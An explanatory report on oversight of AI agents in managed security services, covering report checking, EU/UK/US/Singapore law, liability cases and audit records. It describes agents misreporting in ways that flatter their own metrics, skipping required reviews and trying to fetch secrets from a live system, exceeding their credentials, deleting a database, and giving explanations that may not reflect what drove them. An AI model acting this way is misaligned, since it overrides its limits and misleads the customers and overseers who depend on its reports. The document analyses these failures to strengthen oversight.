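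Suppose a provider with 400 customers sends 60 reports on confirmed attacks, 400 monthly reports and 8,000 routine notices a month. Checking the attack reports at 30 minutes each takes 30 hours. If code calculates the figures in the monthly reports, an analyst can check the commentary in about five minutes per customer, or 33 hours in total. Reading every routine notice at two minutes each would take 267 hours, but reading a sample of 300 takes ten. With sampling, all the checks take about 73 hours a month, less than half of one analyst's time.

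Urgency is a poor reason to skip the check. A customer whose accounts are under attack at midnight needs three verified sentences and a phone call, and the full report can wait until morning. The checklist by Okada and colleagues includes the current state of the investigation and the next steps, which makes it easier to send a short first version without suggesting the case is closed.

### Corrections and disclosure

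Some errors will still reach customers. If the provider only replaces the file in its customer portal, a manager who downloaded the old version may never notice. The provider should send a correction to everyone who received the original, giving the wrong statement, the right one and the decisions the error could affect. If an account reported as locked is still open, an analyst should phone the customer. The customer also has to pass the correction on to anyone it sent the original to, such as an insurer.

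An error in one report may also appear in others. If a software update made the agent label UTC times as local time, every report sent to any customer since that update may be wrong. The provider should search for all the affected reports rather than wait for each customer to complain.

Customers have good reason to want to know that software drafted a report, because fluent text no longer shows that somebody understood the case. A standard line such as "AI may have contributed to this report" is of little use because it would apply whether software corrected a comma or invented a timeline, and readers would soon ignore it. A more useful note would be: "Software drafted this report from sign-in and mail logs. The analyst named below checked the times, actions and conclusions. Nobody has reviewed the background section on similar attacks."

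Disclosure doesn't excuse mistakes. The security chief of an in-house SOC told Thurner and colleagues that customers hit by ransomware because of a model's error "won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability."

### When automation reports on its own performance

The provider has an incentive to make its service look good, and the monthly report is part of its argument for renewing the contract. If the agent both decides the cases and supplies the figures for the report, its mistakes can make the reported results look better.

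Suppose a customer has 1,000 cases in a month. The agent closes 900 in two minutes each, and analysts spend an hour on each of the other 100, so the average time per case is 7.8 minutes. If the agent also wrongly dismisses ten real attacks among those 100, taking two minutes on each, the average falls to about 7.2 minutes and the report shows ten fewer attacks. A false alarm can also improve the report's figures, if the agent isolates a healthy laptop and the report counts it as a threat contained.

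This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. For instance, Hovor's figure of more than 60% less alert noise measures how much the triage agent removes, and it comes without a count of real attacks among the removed alerts. Those alerts may all have been noise, but a customer can't tell from the percentage.

A fixed script should calculate the monthly figures from data in the ticketing system and the tools that carried out the actions, using definitions that the customer has seen. The report should show response times alongside the number of wrongful isolations, the missed attacks discovered later, and the results of the provider's sampling. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the agent's results should approve the report.

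Customers can also check the monthly report themselves by picking five cases, including two that the agent closed as harmless, and asking the provider for the underlying log entries. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the request will show whether the provider can produce the evidence behind its figures.

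## What do laws and official standards require of the provider?

Two people at managed providers in the EU gave Thurner and colleagues opposite answers to this question. An analyst was convinced that there were no regulations "at all" and wanted lawyers to speak up. An engineer called the rules "showstoppers", especially for automation with language models. The researchers found a surprising number of such contradictions among their EU participants, while US participants worried far less about legal limits.

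EU law has covered managed security providers by name for several years, so the analyst is wrong. The engineer is mostly wrong too, because none of the laws discussed below requires a provider to get a person's approval before software isolates a machine or closes an alert. The laws require providers to secure their own systems, report serious incidents and, in some cases, keep particular records. Advice on human review comes mainly from voluntary guidance. The EU's AI Act has a binding rule on human oversight, but that rule probably doesn't cover most security agents and does not apply yet.

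### What NIS2 requires

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, binds companies through the national laws that implement it. It defines a managed security service provider as one that carries out or helps with cybersecurity risk management, such as by running a SOC for a customer. It generally covers providers with at least 50 staff, or with a turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million, so many smaller providers fall outside it.

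The EU's detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690*, which is binding and applies directly in every member state. It took effect on 7 November 2024, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*, and it covers businesses including managed security providers, cloud companies and data centres. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published a non-binding guide to the technical measures.

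Several of those measures affect a security agent without mentioning one:

- Changes to software must be documented and, depending on the risk, tested before they go live. A new detection rule or a new model behind the agent would normally count as such a change.
- The provider must restrict administrator privileges as far as possible. A single agent credential that works at all 400 customers would be hard to defend under this rule.
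- Monitoring must be automated where feasible, and the provider must carry it out in a way that keeps both false alarms and missed threats low.
- The provider must record its response to incidents and review them afterwards to find the cause.

These duties apply to the systems the provider uses to run its business and deliver its service, which surely include an agent that can lock customers' accounts. But the rule on false alarms and missed threats covers monitoring of the provider's own systems, so a customer probably could not rely on it when an agent misjudges an alert from the customer's laptop.

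NIS2 also requires a company's management to approve and oversee its security measures. That duty applies to the security programme as a whole, so a board could meet it by approving a policy that lets software isolate office laptops on its own, provided the board understood the risk and checked the results.

### When a provider must report an incident

Suppose an intruder steals the credentials of a provider's agent, and the provider confirms this at 23:40 on a Thursday. If the incident is significant, NIS2 sets these deadlines:

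- Friday, 23:40: an early warning to the national authority, within 24 hours of becoming aware.
- Sunday, 23:40: a fuller notification with a first assessment of severity and impact, within 72 hours of becoming aware.
- One month after that notification: a final report with the likely root cause. If the incident is still going on, a progress report takes its place until the provider has dealt with it.

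Where appropriate, the provider must also tell customers whose service the incident is likely to affect.

Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, stresses in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 of 17 October 2024* that the implementing regulation defines which incidents are significant. For a managed security provider, the triggers include a complete outage of more than 30 minutes, limited availability for more than 5% of its EU users for more than an hour, and a suspected malicious compromise of data connected with the service. A direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower, also counts.

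These thresholds fit outages and break-ins better than bad verdicts. In the earlier example, a faulty rule isolated 800 healthy machines at 400 customers. The customers had an outage, but the provider's own service kept running, so the availability triggers might not apply, though the financial trigger might. A provider with a turnover of €8 million reaches the financial limit at €400,000, and if it paid each customer €1,100 in compensation, the total would be €440,000. Whether it had to report could then depend on how much compensation it chose to pay and whether all of it counts as direct loss.

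Stopping a faulty agent could itself be reportable, though that does not justify leaving it running. If the provider switches off automated response for everyone and needs two hours to repair the rule, customers may be without a function they pay for, which could count as limited availability.

Missed attacks fit the reporting rules even less well. When an agent wrongly closes an alert and the intruder later encrypts the customer's files, the compromised systems belong to the customer. A customer covered by NIS2 may have to report the breach, but the provider, whose own systems worked as designed, may have nothing to report.

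The regulation's recitals treat a company as aware of a significant incident once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that the incident has occurred. The regulation does not specify whether a conclusion reached by software is enough to make a company aware. If an agent concludes at 23:45 that someone has broken into the provider's console, and the first analyst reads this at 08:00, more than eight of the 24 hours allowed for reporting may have passed. A cautious provider would count from 23:45 and have the agent alert a person immediately.

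### Financial customers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It comes closer than NIS2 to addressing automated containment, and it is favourable to it. DORA lists automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack among the techniques a firm may use to protect its network. It also requires detection systems that automatically alert the staff responsible for incident response, but it does not specify whether the alert must come before or after the isolation.

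DORA's reporting deadlines are tighter. A firm must send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. If a bank learns of an attack at midnight and classifies it as major at 02:00, the notification is due at 06:00, so the bank needs verified facts about affected systems from its provider well before then.

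A bank that outsources its SOC remains fully responsible for complying with DORA, even if the provider files the notification for it. Supervisors can directly oversee technology suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector. DORA affects other providers mainly through the terms it requires their customers to include in contracts, such as audit rights.

### Certification and product rules

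Regulation 2025/37, in force since February 2025, allows the EU to create certification schemes for managed security services. Before that, the EU's certification law covered only technology products, services and processes. A scheme must address the competence of the staff who provide the service, internal quality procedures, and records of who accessed which data and when. A scheme could test competence by checking whether reviewers can judge an agent's work, but the regulation doesn't require this.

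The regulation only makes certification possible. The Commission asked ENISA in 2025 to prepare a first scheme but does not appear to have adopted one by December 2026, so no provider can yet hold such a certificate. Certification will be voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory.

Toolmakers face a separate law. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that since 11 September 2026, makers of software and hardware sold in the EU have had 24 hours to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. EDR software installed on a laptop would normally be covered. Cloud services are generally exempt unless a covered product needs them for one of its functions. Many security agents run as cloud services, so the same agent might be covered as part of an EDR product but exempt when sold alone. The reporting duty doesn't concern human review.

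### Does the AI Act's oversight rule reach a security agent?

Article 14 of the AI Act would matter greatly to providers if it applied. It requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

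The oversight has to be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and its setting, so it would not require approval before every action. Where the risk is a wrongly isolated laptop, a working stop control and review after the action might well be enough. The provider would have the maker's duties if it built the agent itself and the user's duties if it bought the agent.

Both sets of duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended use is on a list that covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections, but not security operations.

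The critical infrastructure entry comes closest to covering automated remediation. It applies to AI used as a safety component in managing digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. That would seem to rule out an agent that isolates machines at a water company, even though cutting off the wrong controller could stop a pump. The recital's examples of safety components are fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure.

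On the best reading, therefore, most security agents fall outside Article 14, even when they protect critical infrastructure. A recital guides how courts read a law but does not create a rule by itself, so someone could still argue that an agent able to stop a water supply is a safety component, whatever its maker intended. That argument has some merit as policy but is legally weak, because legislators considered cybersecurity components and excluded them.

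Some agents could fall inside:

- Insider-threat tools: the employment entry covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. An agent that scores employees for suspicious conduct and sends the results to their managers may well qualify.
- Mixed uses: if the agent protecting the water company's network also adjusts the pumps, its purpose is no longer solely cybersecurity.
- Regulated products: an agent built into a medical device could count as one of its safety components.

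The first case is the most likely to surprise a provider. Checking whether the accountant's foreign sign-in is unusual for her also means judging an employee's behaviour, but only to find an intruder. The purpose changes if the customer starts using the same records to discipline staff who work from abroad without permission. The Act exempts listed systems that pose little risk, unless they profile people.

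As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind any security agent, even one in these categories. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

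An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already covers a few extreme cases. It restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Locking the accountant out for one night probably isn't serious enough to qualify, but dismissing her because an agent labelled her an insider threat would qualify if nobody examined the evidence first.

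### The UK's unfinished bill

The UK has no cybersecurity law of this kind for managed services. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would amend 2018 regulations to cover them, but it had not become law by the end of November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered Lords amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would consider the bill again on 7 December.

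The UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025) lists security operations centres as an example of a managed service. The duties would cover medium and large providers, including foreign ones serving customers in the UK. Small providers would be exempt unless a regulator designated them as critical suppliers. An amendment to the bill was proposed in the Lords to limit the definition to providers with privileged access, meaning those able to change settings, install software or exercise administrative control. A provider that isolates machines would qualify under either definition, but one that only reads logs might not.

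Covered providers would have to register with the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, and take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect the systems behind their service. They would also have to report significant incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* lists maximum fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, and £10 million or 2% for lesser ones.

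After the full report, the provider would also have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed and inform them. Business Quarter points out that a genuine warning can look like a scam, since both may tell people to change their passwords. Exclaimer, an email software company, found that 46% of 1,000 UK adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. A managed provider should agree with each customer in advance how it will send these warnings and how the customer can verify them.

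These duties would not take effect immediately on Royal Assent. The government plans to set the security requirements and reporting thresholds in secondary legislation, after consultation. Until the thresholds are set, nobody can know whether a mass wrongful isolation would count as a significant incident. The government's factsheet contains no rule on human review of automated decisions.

Narayan, the UK minister for AI, told Parliament in October that the government was preparing for serious incidents in which AI agents behave unexpectedly or exceed their instructions, and that it would create a specialist team to respond to major ones (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it find out how AI-related incidents happen.

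Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose company sells AI security, objects that a business cannot lose oversight it never had, and reports that the minister could not immediately give an example of what the clause would cover. If an agent uses its credentials at thirty companies outside its task, the provider has plainly lost control of it. If an agent acts within its permissions but isolates 800 healthy machines, the provider could argue that it never lost control and that the agent simply made a mistake. A provider whose reviewers approve everything unread could make the same argument, even though they exercise no real oversight.

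Most near misses would also fall outside the bill's reporting requirements. A company would not have to report events like those at Miller's own company, where agents skipped required reviews and in one case tried to fetch secrets from a live system before the company's defences stopped them. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the government will look at how companies could identify and report near misses. For a managed provider, the planted errors and wrong proposals that reviewers reject would be an obvious source of such reports.

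Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. He made this political commitment while calling for international safeguards, and it does not oblige a provider to do anything.

### Voluntary standards in the US

The US has no general federal law that regulates managed security providers as NIS2 does. The most influential documents come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and private companies don't have to follow them unless a contract or another rule requires it.

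NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, has changed its approach to outsourcing. The 2012 edition noted that organisations are often unwilling to let an outside provider make operational decisions, such as disconnecting a web server, and described having the provider recommend actions while the customer's team decides. Revision 3 replaced that edition in April 2025 and builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The framework's examples of containment, which NIST does not rank, include security software acting automatically, responders choosing actions by hand, and a managed security provider acting for the customer.

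Revision 3 notes that an organisation's leaders may have the authority to decide on drastic steps, such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services. This agrees with the cost rule for approvals, which requires a person to approve actions on the login server but not on the office laptop. But the guide sets no threshold, so each customer has to decide which of its services are critical.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the same framework to AI. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The part on defence describes how AI can help with work such as sorting alerts and also raises the need for human oversight. The draft doesn't list actions that must wait for approval, so a customer learns very little about who approves which actions from a provider's claim to follow it.

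### Singapore licenses the provider

Since April 2022, Singapore's Cybersecurity Act has required companies to hold a licence to offer SOC monitoring to customers in Singapore, even if they operate from abroad. The only other service that needs a licence is penetration testing, in which a company attacks a customer's systems with permission to find weaknesses. Selling either service without a licence is punishable by a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

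The licensing office checks that the people running the company are fit and proper, for instance that they have no convictions for dishonesty. It does not test how many attacks the security operations centre catches. A company needs the licence because it provides monitoring, and it doesn't need another one to let software isolate machines.

Legislators wrote one of the record-keeping rules in 2018, when people provided the service, and it is now out of date. For each engagement, a licence holder must keep a record for at least three years that includes the name of the person who provided the service. If a software agent closes 95% of a customer's cases, the provider can still enter an analyst's name, but the entry no longer shows that the analyst looked at any of them. A small amendment could require providers to record whether a person or software made each decision.

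### Guidance on AI agents

The most specific official advice on human review applies to AI agents in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies address their joint guidance to any organisation adopting agents. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called for care in 2026. Singapore's digital regulator published a framework in January 2026 that recommends human approval at set checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks that the oversight works.

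When an organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, the UK government's voluntary code of practice for AI security, from January 2025, asks for technical measures that help the oversight reduce that risk. Providers could adopt this standard directly. An approval button with no evidence beside it would be unlikely to meet it.

Guidance can acquire some legal weight over time, though this falls far short of the ban that the engineer feared. NIS2 and the UK bill both require measures suited to the risk and to the state of the art, and a regulator deciding what was suitable may consider what cyber agencies were recommending. After an accident, a provider that had let an agent delete customers' data without approval, against published advice, would find that decision harder to justify.

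| Instrument | Who is bound | Rule on human review | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 and Regulation 2024/2690 | Medium and large managed security providers in the EU | None for single decisions; managers oversee security as a whole | In force; NIS2 works through national laws |
| DORA | EU financial firms; most providers only through contracts | None; permits automated isolation and requires alerts to staff | In force |
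| Regulation 2025/37 | Nobody directly; enables voluntary certificates | None; schemes must cover staff competence | In force, apparently without a scheme |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk AI | People must be able to override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028; most security agents probably outside |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and hardware sold in the EU | None in the reporting duty | Reporting duty in force since September 2026 |
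| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Medium and large managed providers | None in the government's outline; power to gather information on AI incidents | Before Parliament at the end of November |
| NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3 | Nobody; voluntary | Leaders may decide on drastic steps | Final |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Nobody; voluntary | Raises the need for oversight | Preliminary draft published December 2025 |
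| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act | Sellers of SOC monitoring | None; records must name a person | In force |
| Official guidance on AI agents | Nobody; voluntary | Singapore's framework advises approval before irreversible actions | Published |

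## Who is liable for a wrong decision, and what records settle it?

Cybersecurity laws mostly leave contracts and the courts to decide who pays when a provider's agent isolates the wrong machine or closes the wrong alert. Five parties may have contributed to the mistake: the customer, the provider, the maker of the security tool, the supplier of the language model and an analyst.

### Two mistakes and five parties

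In the first of two invented cases, a food wholesaler pays a provider $60,000 a year. At 13:00 on a Tuesday, the maker of the EDR software releases a faulty rule that flags a label-printing program as malware. At 13:04, the provider's agent isolates a computer running that program. The wholesaler had agreed to immediate isolation of office desktops, and its inventory lists this computer as one, but since March the computer has printed every shipping label in the warehouse. No lorry leaves until an analyst releases the computer at 17:10, and the wholesaler loses $180,000.

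The second case concerns an accounting firm that pays the same fee. At 02:10 on a Wednesday, the EDR software flags a service account signing in to a file server. The agent looks for the server under an old name, finds nothing and closes the alert as harmless. Five days later, an intruder encrypts the server and the firm's only backups, costing the firm $900,000.

| Party | Warehouse | Ransomware |
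|---|---|---|
| Customer | Agreed to the isolation of office desktops; left the inventory out of date | Kept its only backups where the intruder could encrypt them |
| Provider | Let the agent isolate without approval; released the computer after four hours | Let the agent close such alerts without a person seeing them |
| Toolmaker | Released the faulty rule | Raised the alert correctly |
| Model supplier | Supplied a model that accepted the rule's verdict | Supplied a model that treated an empty search as reassuring |
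| Analyst | Released the computer | Never saw the alert |

Several parties had some control over the warehouse stoppage, but the provider controlled almost everything about the closed alert. It chose the model, the searches and the types of alert that the agent could close. It can't blame an analyst, because it had decided that no analyst would review the alert. Blaming the agent is also a weak defence, since a company that sells a service is usually responsible for the tools it uses to deliver it.

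Both customers would normally claim against the provider, because their contracts are with the provider. The provider could then try to recover money from the toolmaker or the model supplier under separate contracts, whose terms may be much less generous.

### How contracts divide the loss

Liability depends first on which actions the wholesaler had pre-authorised. If it had agreed to let the provider isolate office desktops, the provider acted with consent even though the verdict was wrong, and the wholesaler would have to show that the provider was careless. If the computer had been on a do-not-isolate list, the isolation itself would have broken the agreement.

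The provider therefore benefits from the customer's duty to keep its asset list current. A fair version of this clause would also give the customer an easy way to report changes and require the provider to apply them within, say, one working day. Otherwise the customer could report the label printer and still be blamed for a wrong decision because the provider hadn't updated the list.

Providers usually promise reasonable skill and care, not that they will catch every attack, so a missed alert is not automatically a breach of contract. The accounting firm would have to show that a competent provider would not have let this agent close this type of alert. The results of the agent's trial and of later sampling could therefore matter as much as the alert itself. Contracts commonly exclude some losses, such as those caused by another company's product. The provider might use such an exclusion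 against the wholesaler, because the toolmaker wrote the faulty rule.

A liability cap limits what the provider pays even when it is at fault. With a cap of one year's fees, the wholesaler could recover at most $60,000 of its $180,000 loss. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, which may include lost sales. If only $8,000 of the loss was for overtime and repairs, the wholesaler might recover just that. Exceptions to the cap are therefore worth negotiating. If the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, meaning a serious failure of care rather than an ordinary mistake, the accounting firm has a reason to argue that the negligence in its case was gross.

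An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, typically when an outsider makes a claim. The wholesaler would want one if a supermarket demanded compensation for late deliveries. Toolmakers' indemnities often cover only claims that the product infringes a patent or copyright, and those would not cover the supermarket's claim.

Caps can leave the provider with most of the loss from a shared fault. If the same faulty rule costs 400 customers $5,000 each, every claim is well below the cap in the customer's contract, and the provider may owe $2 million. If the provider's contract with the toolmaker limits recovery to $300,000, the provider bears the other $1.7 million. A small provider might not survive this, and then the customers' contractual rights would be worth little.

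### When a response-time promise discourages care

Response-time promises usually appear in a service-level agreement, which also sets the credit the customer receives when the provider is late. Help Net Security reports that Critical Start backs its agents with contractual promises that the company says no AI-first competitor has matched. The announcement doesn't include the response times or the compensation.

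Suppose a provider promises a verdict within 15 minutes and owes a $250 credit if it is late. After 13 minutes, an analyst still doesn't know why the search for the file server returned nothing, and finding out will take another 20 minutes. Finishing the investigation would therefore cost the provider $250. Closing the alert now would meet the deadline, and if that decision is wrong, it costs the provider nothing unless somebody discovers the mistake.

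If the extra 20 minutes reveal an attack in one of every 50 such cases, the provider pays $12,500 in credits for each attack it catches this way. That is far less than the $900,000 the customer could lose. But the provider's liability is capped at $60,000, so hurrying is cheaper for it whenever the chance of having to pay for a missed attack is below 12,500 / 60,000, or about 21%. This calculation leaves out the customers the provider would lose after a disaster, which may be its strongest reason to be careful.

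An agent could meet the promise by closing every alert in ten seconds. A better contract would stop the clock once the provider has taken a safe interim step and told the customer what it still needs to find out. It would also set a deadline for releasing wrongly isolated machines. The wholesaler's computer was taken offline four minutes after the bad rule came out, and a 30-minute limit on release would have helped far more than faster isolation.

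Lawsuits may instead slow providers down. Pinsent Masons' *Cost of data breach investigations might rise in light of US case* (2016) reports that when a casino company sued the security firm Trustwave, the lawyer Ian Birdsey predicted that such firms might take longer over investigations. That would make the work more expensive, though the customer in the file-server case needed a longer investigation.

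### What the courts have decided

The casino company was Affinity Gaming, which hired Trustwave in October 2013 after banks and law enforcement alerted it to a theft of payment card data. Trustwave finished in January 2014. Affinity says that in April, the accounting firm Ernst & Young found Affinity's systems still infected. GGB News reports that the theft exposed the data of up to 300,000 customers and used up $1.2 million of Affinity's $5 million insurance policy. Trustwave disputed the allegations.

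*Trustwave Must Face Casino Co.'s Fraud Claims in Breach Row* (Trader, 2016) reports that in September 2016 a federal judge in Nevada let Affinity's claims against Trustwave for breach of contract and fraud continue. The judge dismissed the claims for gross negligence and negligent misrepresentation but allowed Affinity to amend them. At this stage, a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not establish that Trustwave did anything wrong. The ruling is the latest development listed in Law360's *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc* (2015), which gives no final outcome.

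The fraud claims rested on what Trustwave had allegedly led Affinity to believe about its abilities. A provider could face a similar claim if it tells customers that analysts review every case but its software closes half of them without an analyst seeing them.

A newer suit against Trustwave is closer to the accounting firm's case. CoWorx Staffing Services suffered a ransomware attack in April 2024, and its insurer, ACE American, paid more than $500,000. ACE then sued Trustwave, which monitored CoWorx's systems, and Congruity 360, which supplied its virtual machines. An insurer that pays a claim can often take over the customer's right to sue, which lawyers call subrogation.

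According to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025), ACE alleges that Congruity never set up multi-factor authentication, although its contract required it. According to Carrier Management (2025), ACE claims that Trustwave failed to rate an event "high" or "critical" and failed to alert CoWorx. The attackers encrypted the machines five days later. ACE argues that with a proper warning, CoWorx would have backed up its files and would not have had to buy the decryption key.

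ACE will therefore have to prove that the rating was wrong and that CoWorx would have acted in time. The accounting firm would face the same difficulty, because the provider could argue that none of its staff would have read a warning at 02:10. It may matter little whether software or a person rated the event, since ACE is suing the company. Law360's *ACE AMERICAN INSURANCE COMPANY v. CONGRUITY 360, LLC et al* (2025) lists no coverage after the week of filing, so these remain allegations.

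ACE also claims breach of an implied warranty, a promise the law adds to a contract. *Trustwave Must Face Some Insurer Claims Over Data Breach* (Salvatore, 2016) reports that a Delaware judge dismissed such claims in another insurer's suit against Trustwave but let other claims go ahead. That ruling doesn't bind the federal court in New Jersey where ACE filed.

An earlier ACE case was about who should have kept a contact list current. A Boston law firm paid a ransom of more than $2 million after an attack involving the software company Accellion. HeplerBroom reports that Accellion blamed the firm for not updating its details in the emergency notification system, while ACE said the firm had told Accellion which employees had left. The case settled in December 2022, so no court decided who was right. A dated log of changes to the contact list would have resolved most of the dispute.

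Mealey's' *Delaware High Court* (2026) reports that on 13 February, Delaware's Supreme Court revived a suit by insurers seeking to recover from their customers' application provider the cost of responding to a ransomware attack. A lawyer told Law360 that companies should worry because near-identical contracts, which make it easier to serve many customers, can be used against them in such cases. Managed security providers also serve many customers under similar contracts.

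One customer, an investment company, did win at trial after a 2021 email breach. Konieczny (2026), in *Insurer, IT Co. Settle Coverage Claims Suit In Colo*, reports that a jury found its IT provider, All Copy Products, liable for misrepresentations and for breaching its cybersecurity agreement. The judgment was nearly $4 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit, IT Services Firm Settle Cyber Breach Coverage Case* (2026). All Copy's insurer, again ACE, argued that it owed no coverage, and the parties settled that dispute in January 2026. A customer should therefore ask what a provider's insurance covers and whether that includes decisions made by software.

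### Comparisons from a help desk and an airline

Clorox is suing Cognizant, which ran its IT help desk, for about $380 million over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleges that the attacker phoned the help desk, asked for employees' passwords and got them. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes Cognizant's reply that it provided only limited help desk services and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

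Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* explains why the claim is still as large as $380 million. The 2013 contract capped damages but made exceptions for gross negligence and for obligations about data. The court declined to dismiss the claim at the outset and treated password resets as a critical security function rather than a minor administrative task. A court might take a similar view of closing alerts or approving actions. If so, a provider whose analysts approve everything unread would risk losing the protection of its cap. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the suit continue. Clorox has not yet proved its allegations at trial.

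Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike is a closer parallel to the warehouse because it concerns an automatic software update. On 19 July 2024, the defective update crashed 8.5 million computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and puts its losses at more than $500 million.

Delta says that CrowdStrike released the update without testing it properly or trying it on a few machines first, and without Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement authorised it to access and update Delta's systems, according to ch-aviation. The provider and the wholesaler would have the same argument about scope, since permission to act doesn't settle whether the customer also accepted the risk of a careless action.

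CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blame Delta for its slow recovery, saying it had outdated systems and refused their offers of help. United Airlines cancelled only about 1,500 flights, which partly supports this argument, although the two airlines' systems may have differed in ways that were nobody's fault.

In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). By June 2026, each company had sued the other and both claims were still pending (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage*, 2026). Passengers, who have no contract with CrowdStrike, are also trying to sue it, and one asked the US Supreme Court in September to hear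 his case (Curley, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*, 2026).

None of these disputes is about an AI agent's remediation, and no court appears to have decided one that is. Private settlements may keep such disputes out of public view.

### What an audit record must contain

Clorox says it has recordings of the calls in which the help desk gave out the passwords, which are far better evidence than a ticket reading "password reset, identity confirmed". An audit record should do the same for an agent's decisions. For the warehouse, it might contain:

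| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The alert, the flagged file's fingerprint, and the inventory entry as it stood at 13:04 |
| Versions | The detection rule, the model, the agent's instructions and its permissions |
| Verdict | Malicious, with a score of 97; isolation required 90 |
| Action | The exact command, its target, and the EDR software's confirmation |
| Approver | Nobody on the day; the wholesaler's operations director agreed to the policy in January |
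| What the approver saw | The policy text and a list of 212 office desktops |
| Timing | Rule released 13:00, isolation 13:04, customer's call 13:20, release 17:10 |
| Reversal | The analyst who released the computer, and the check that it was back online |

The toolmaker's rule and the outdated inventory led to the isolation. The computer was offline for 246 minutes, 230 of them after the wholesaler called. If the loss grew evenly, about $168,000 of the $180,000 arose after the provider knew something was wrong, so most of the loss came from the slow release.

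In the ransomware case, the record has to include searches that found nothing, with the exact search terms. Otherwise, nobody could discover that the agent had used the server's old name. The provider should also save the model's full input and output, because the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time anyone reviews the decision.

The record needs to last for years. Affinity sued almost two years after Trustwave finished its work, and ACE sued 17 months after the attack on CoWorx. The provider and the customer also need to trust the record. The agent should not have permission to edit it, and the provider could send the customer a digital fingerprint of each day's entries, which would reveal later changes.

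### Why a model's explanation is not enough

An agent's written reasons belong in the record, but they don't prove why it acted. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database gave a plausible account that may not have described what led it to do so. Similarly, an agent might write that it closed the file-server alert because "the account runs nightly backups", when the deciding factor was the empty search.

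The provider can test whether the agent's stated reason mattered by removing the backup information and running the case 20 times on the same version. If the agent still closes the alert 19 times, the stated reason probably made little difference. If it closes the alert only three times, the explanation is more believable. The test shows how the agent tends to behave, but it doesn't show what happened during the original run.

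### A fair review after an error

The provider should first preserve the records before an update or a scheduled deletion removes them. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should lead the review, and the customer should be able to read the evidence. The reviewer has to separate what people knew at the time from what became obvious later.

After an analyst approves a bad action, the provider can show the same screen to five colleagues who don't know the outcome. If four of them also approve it, disciplining the analyst will achieve little, because the next person would probably make the same mistake. The provider should instead change the screen, the time allowed or the rule.

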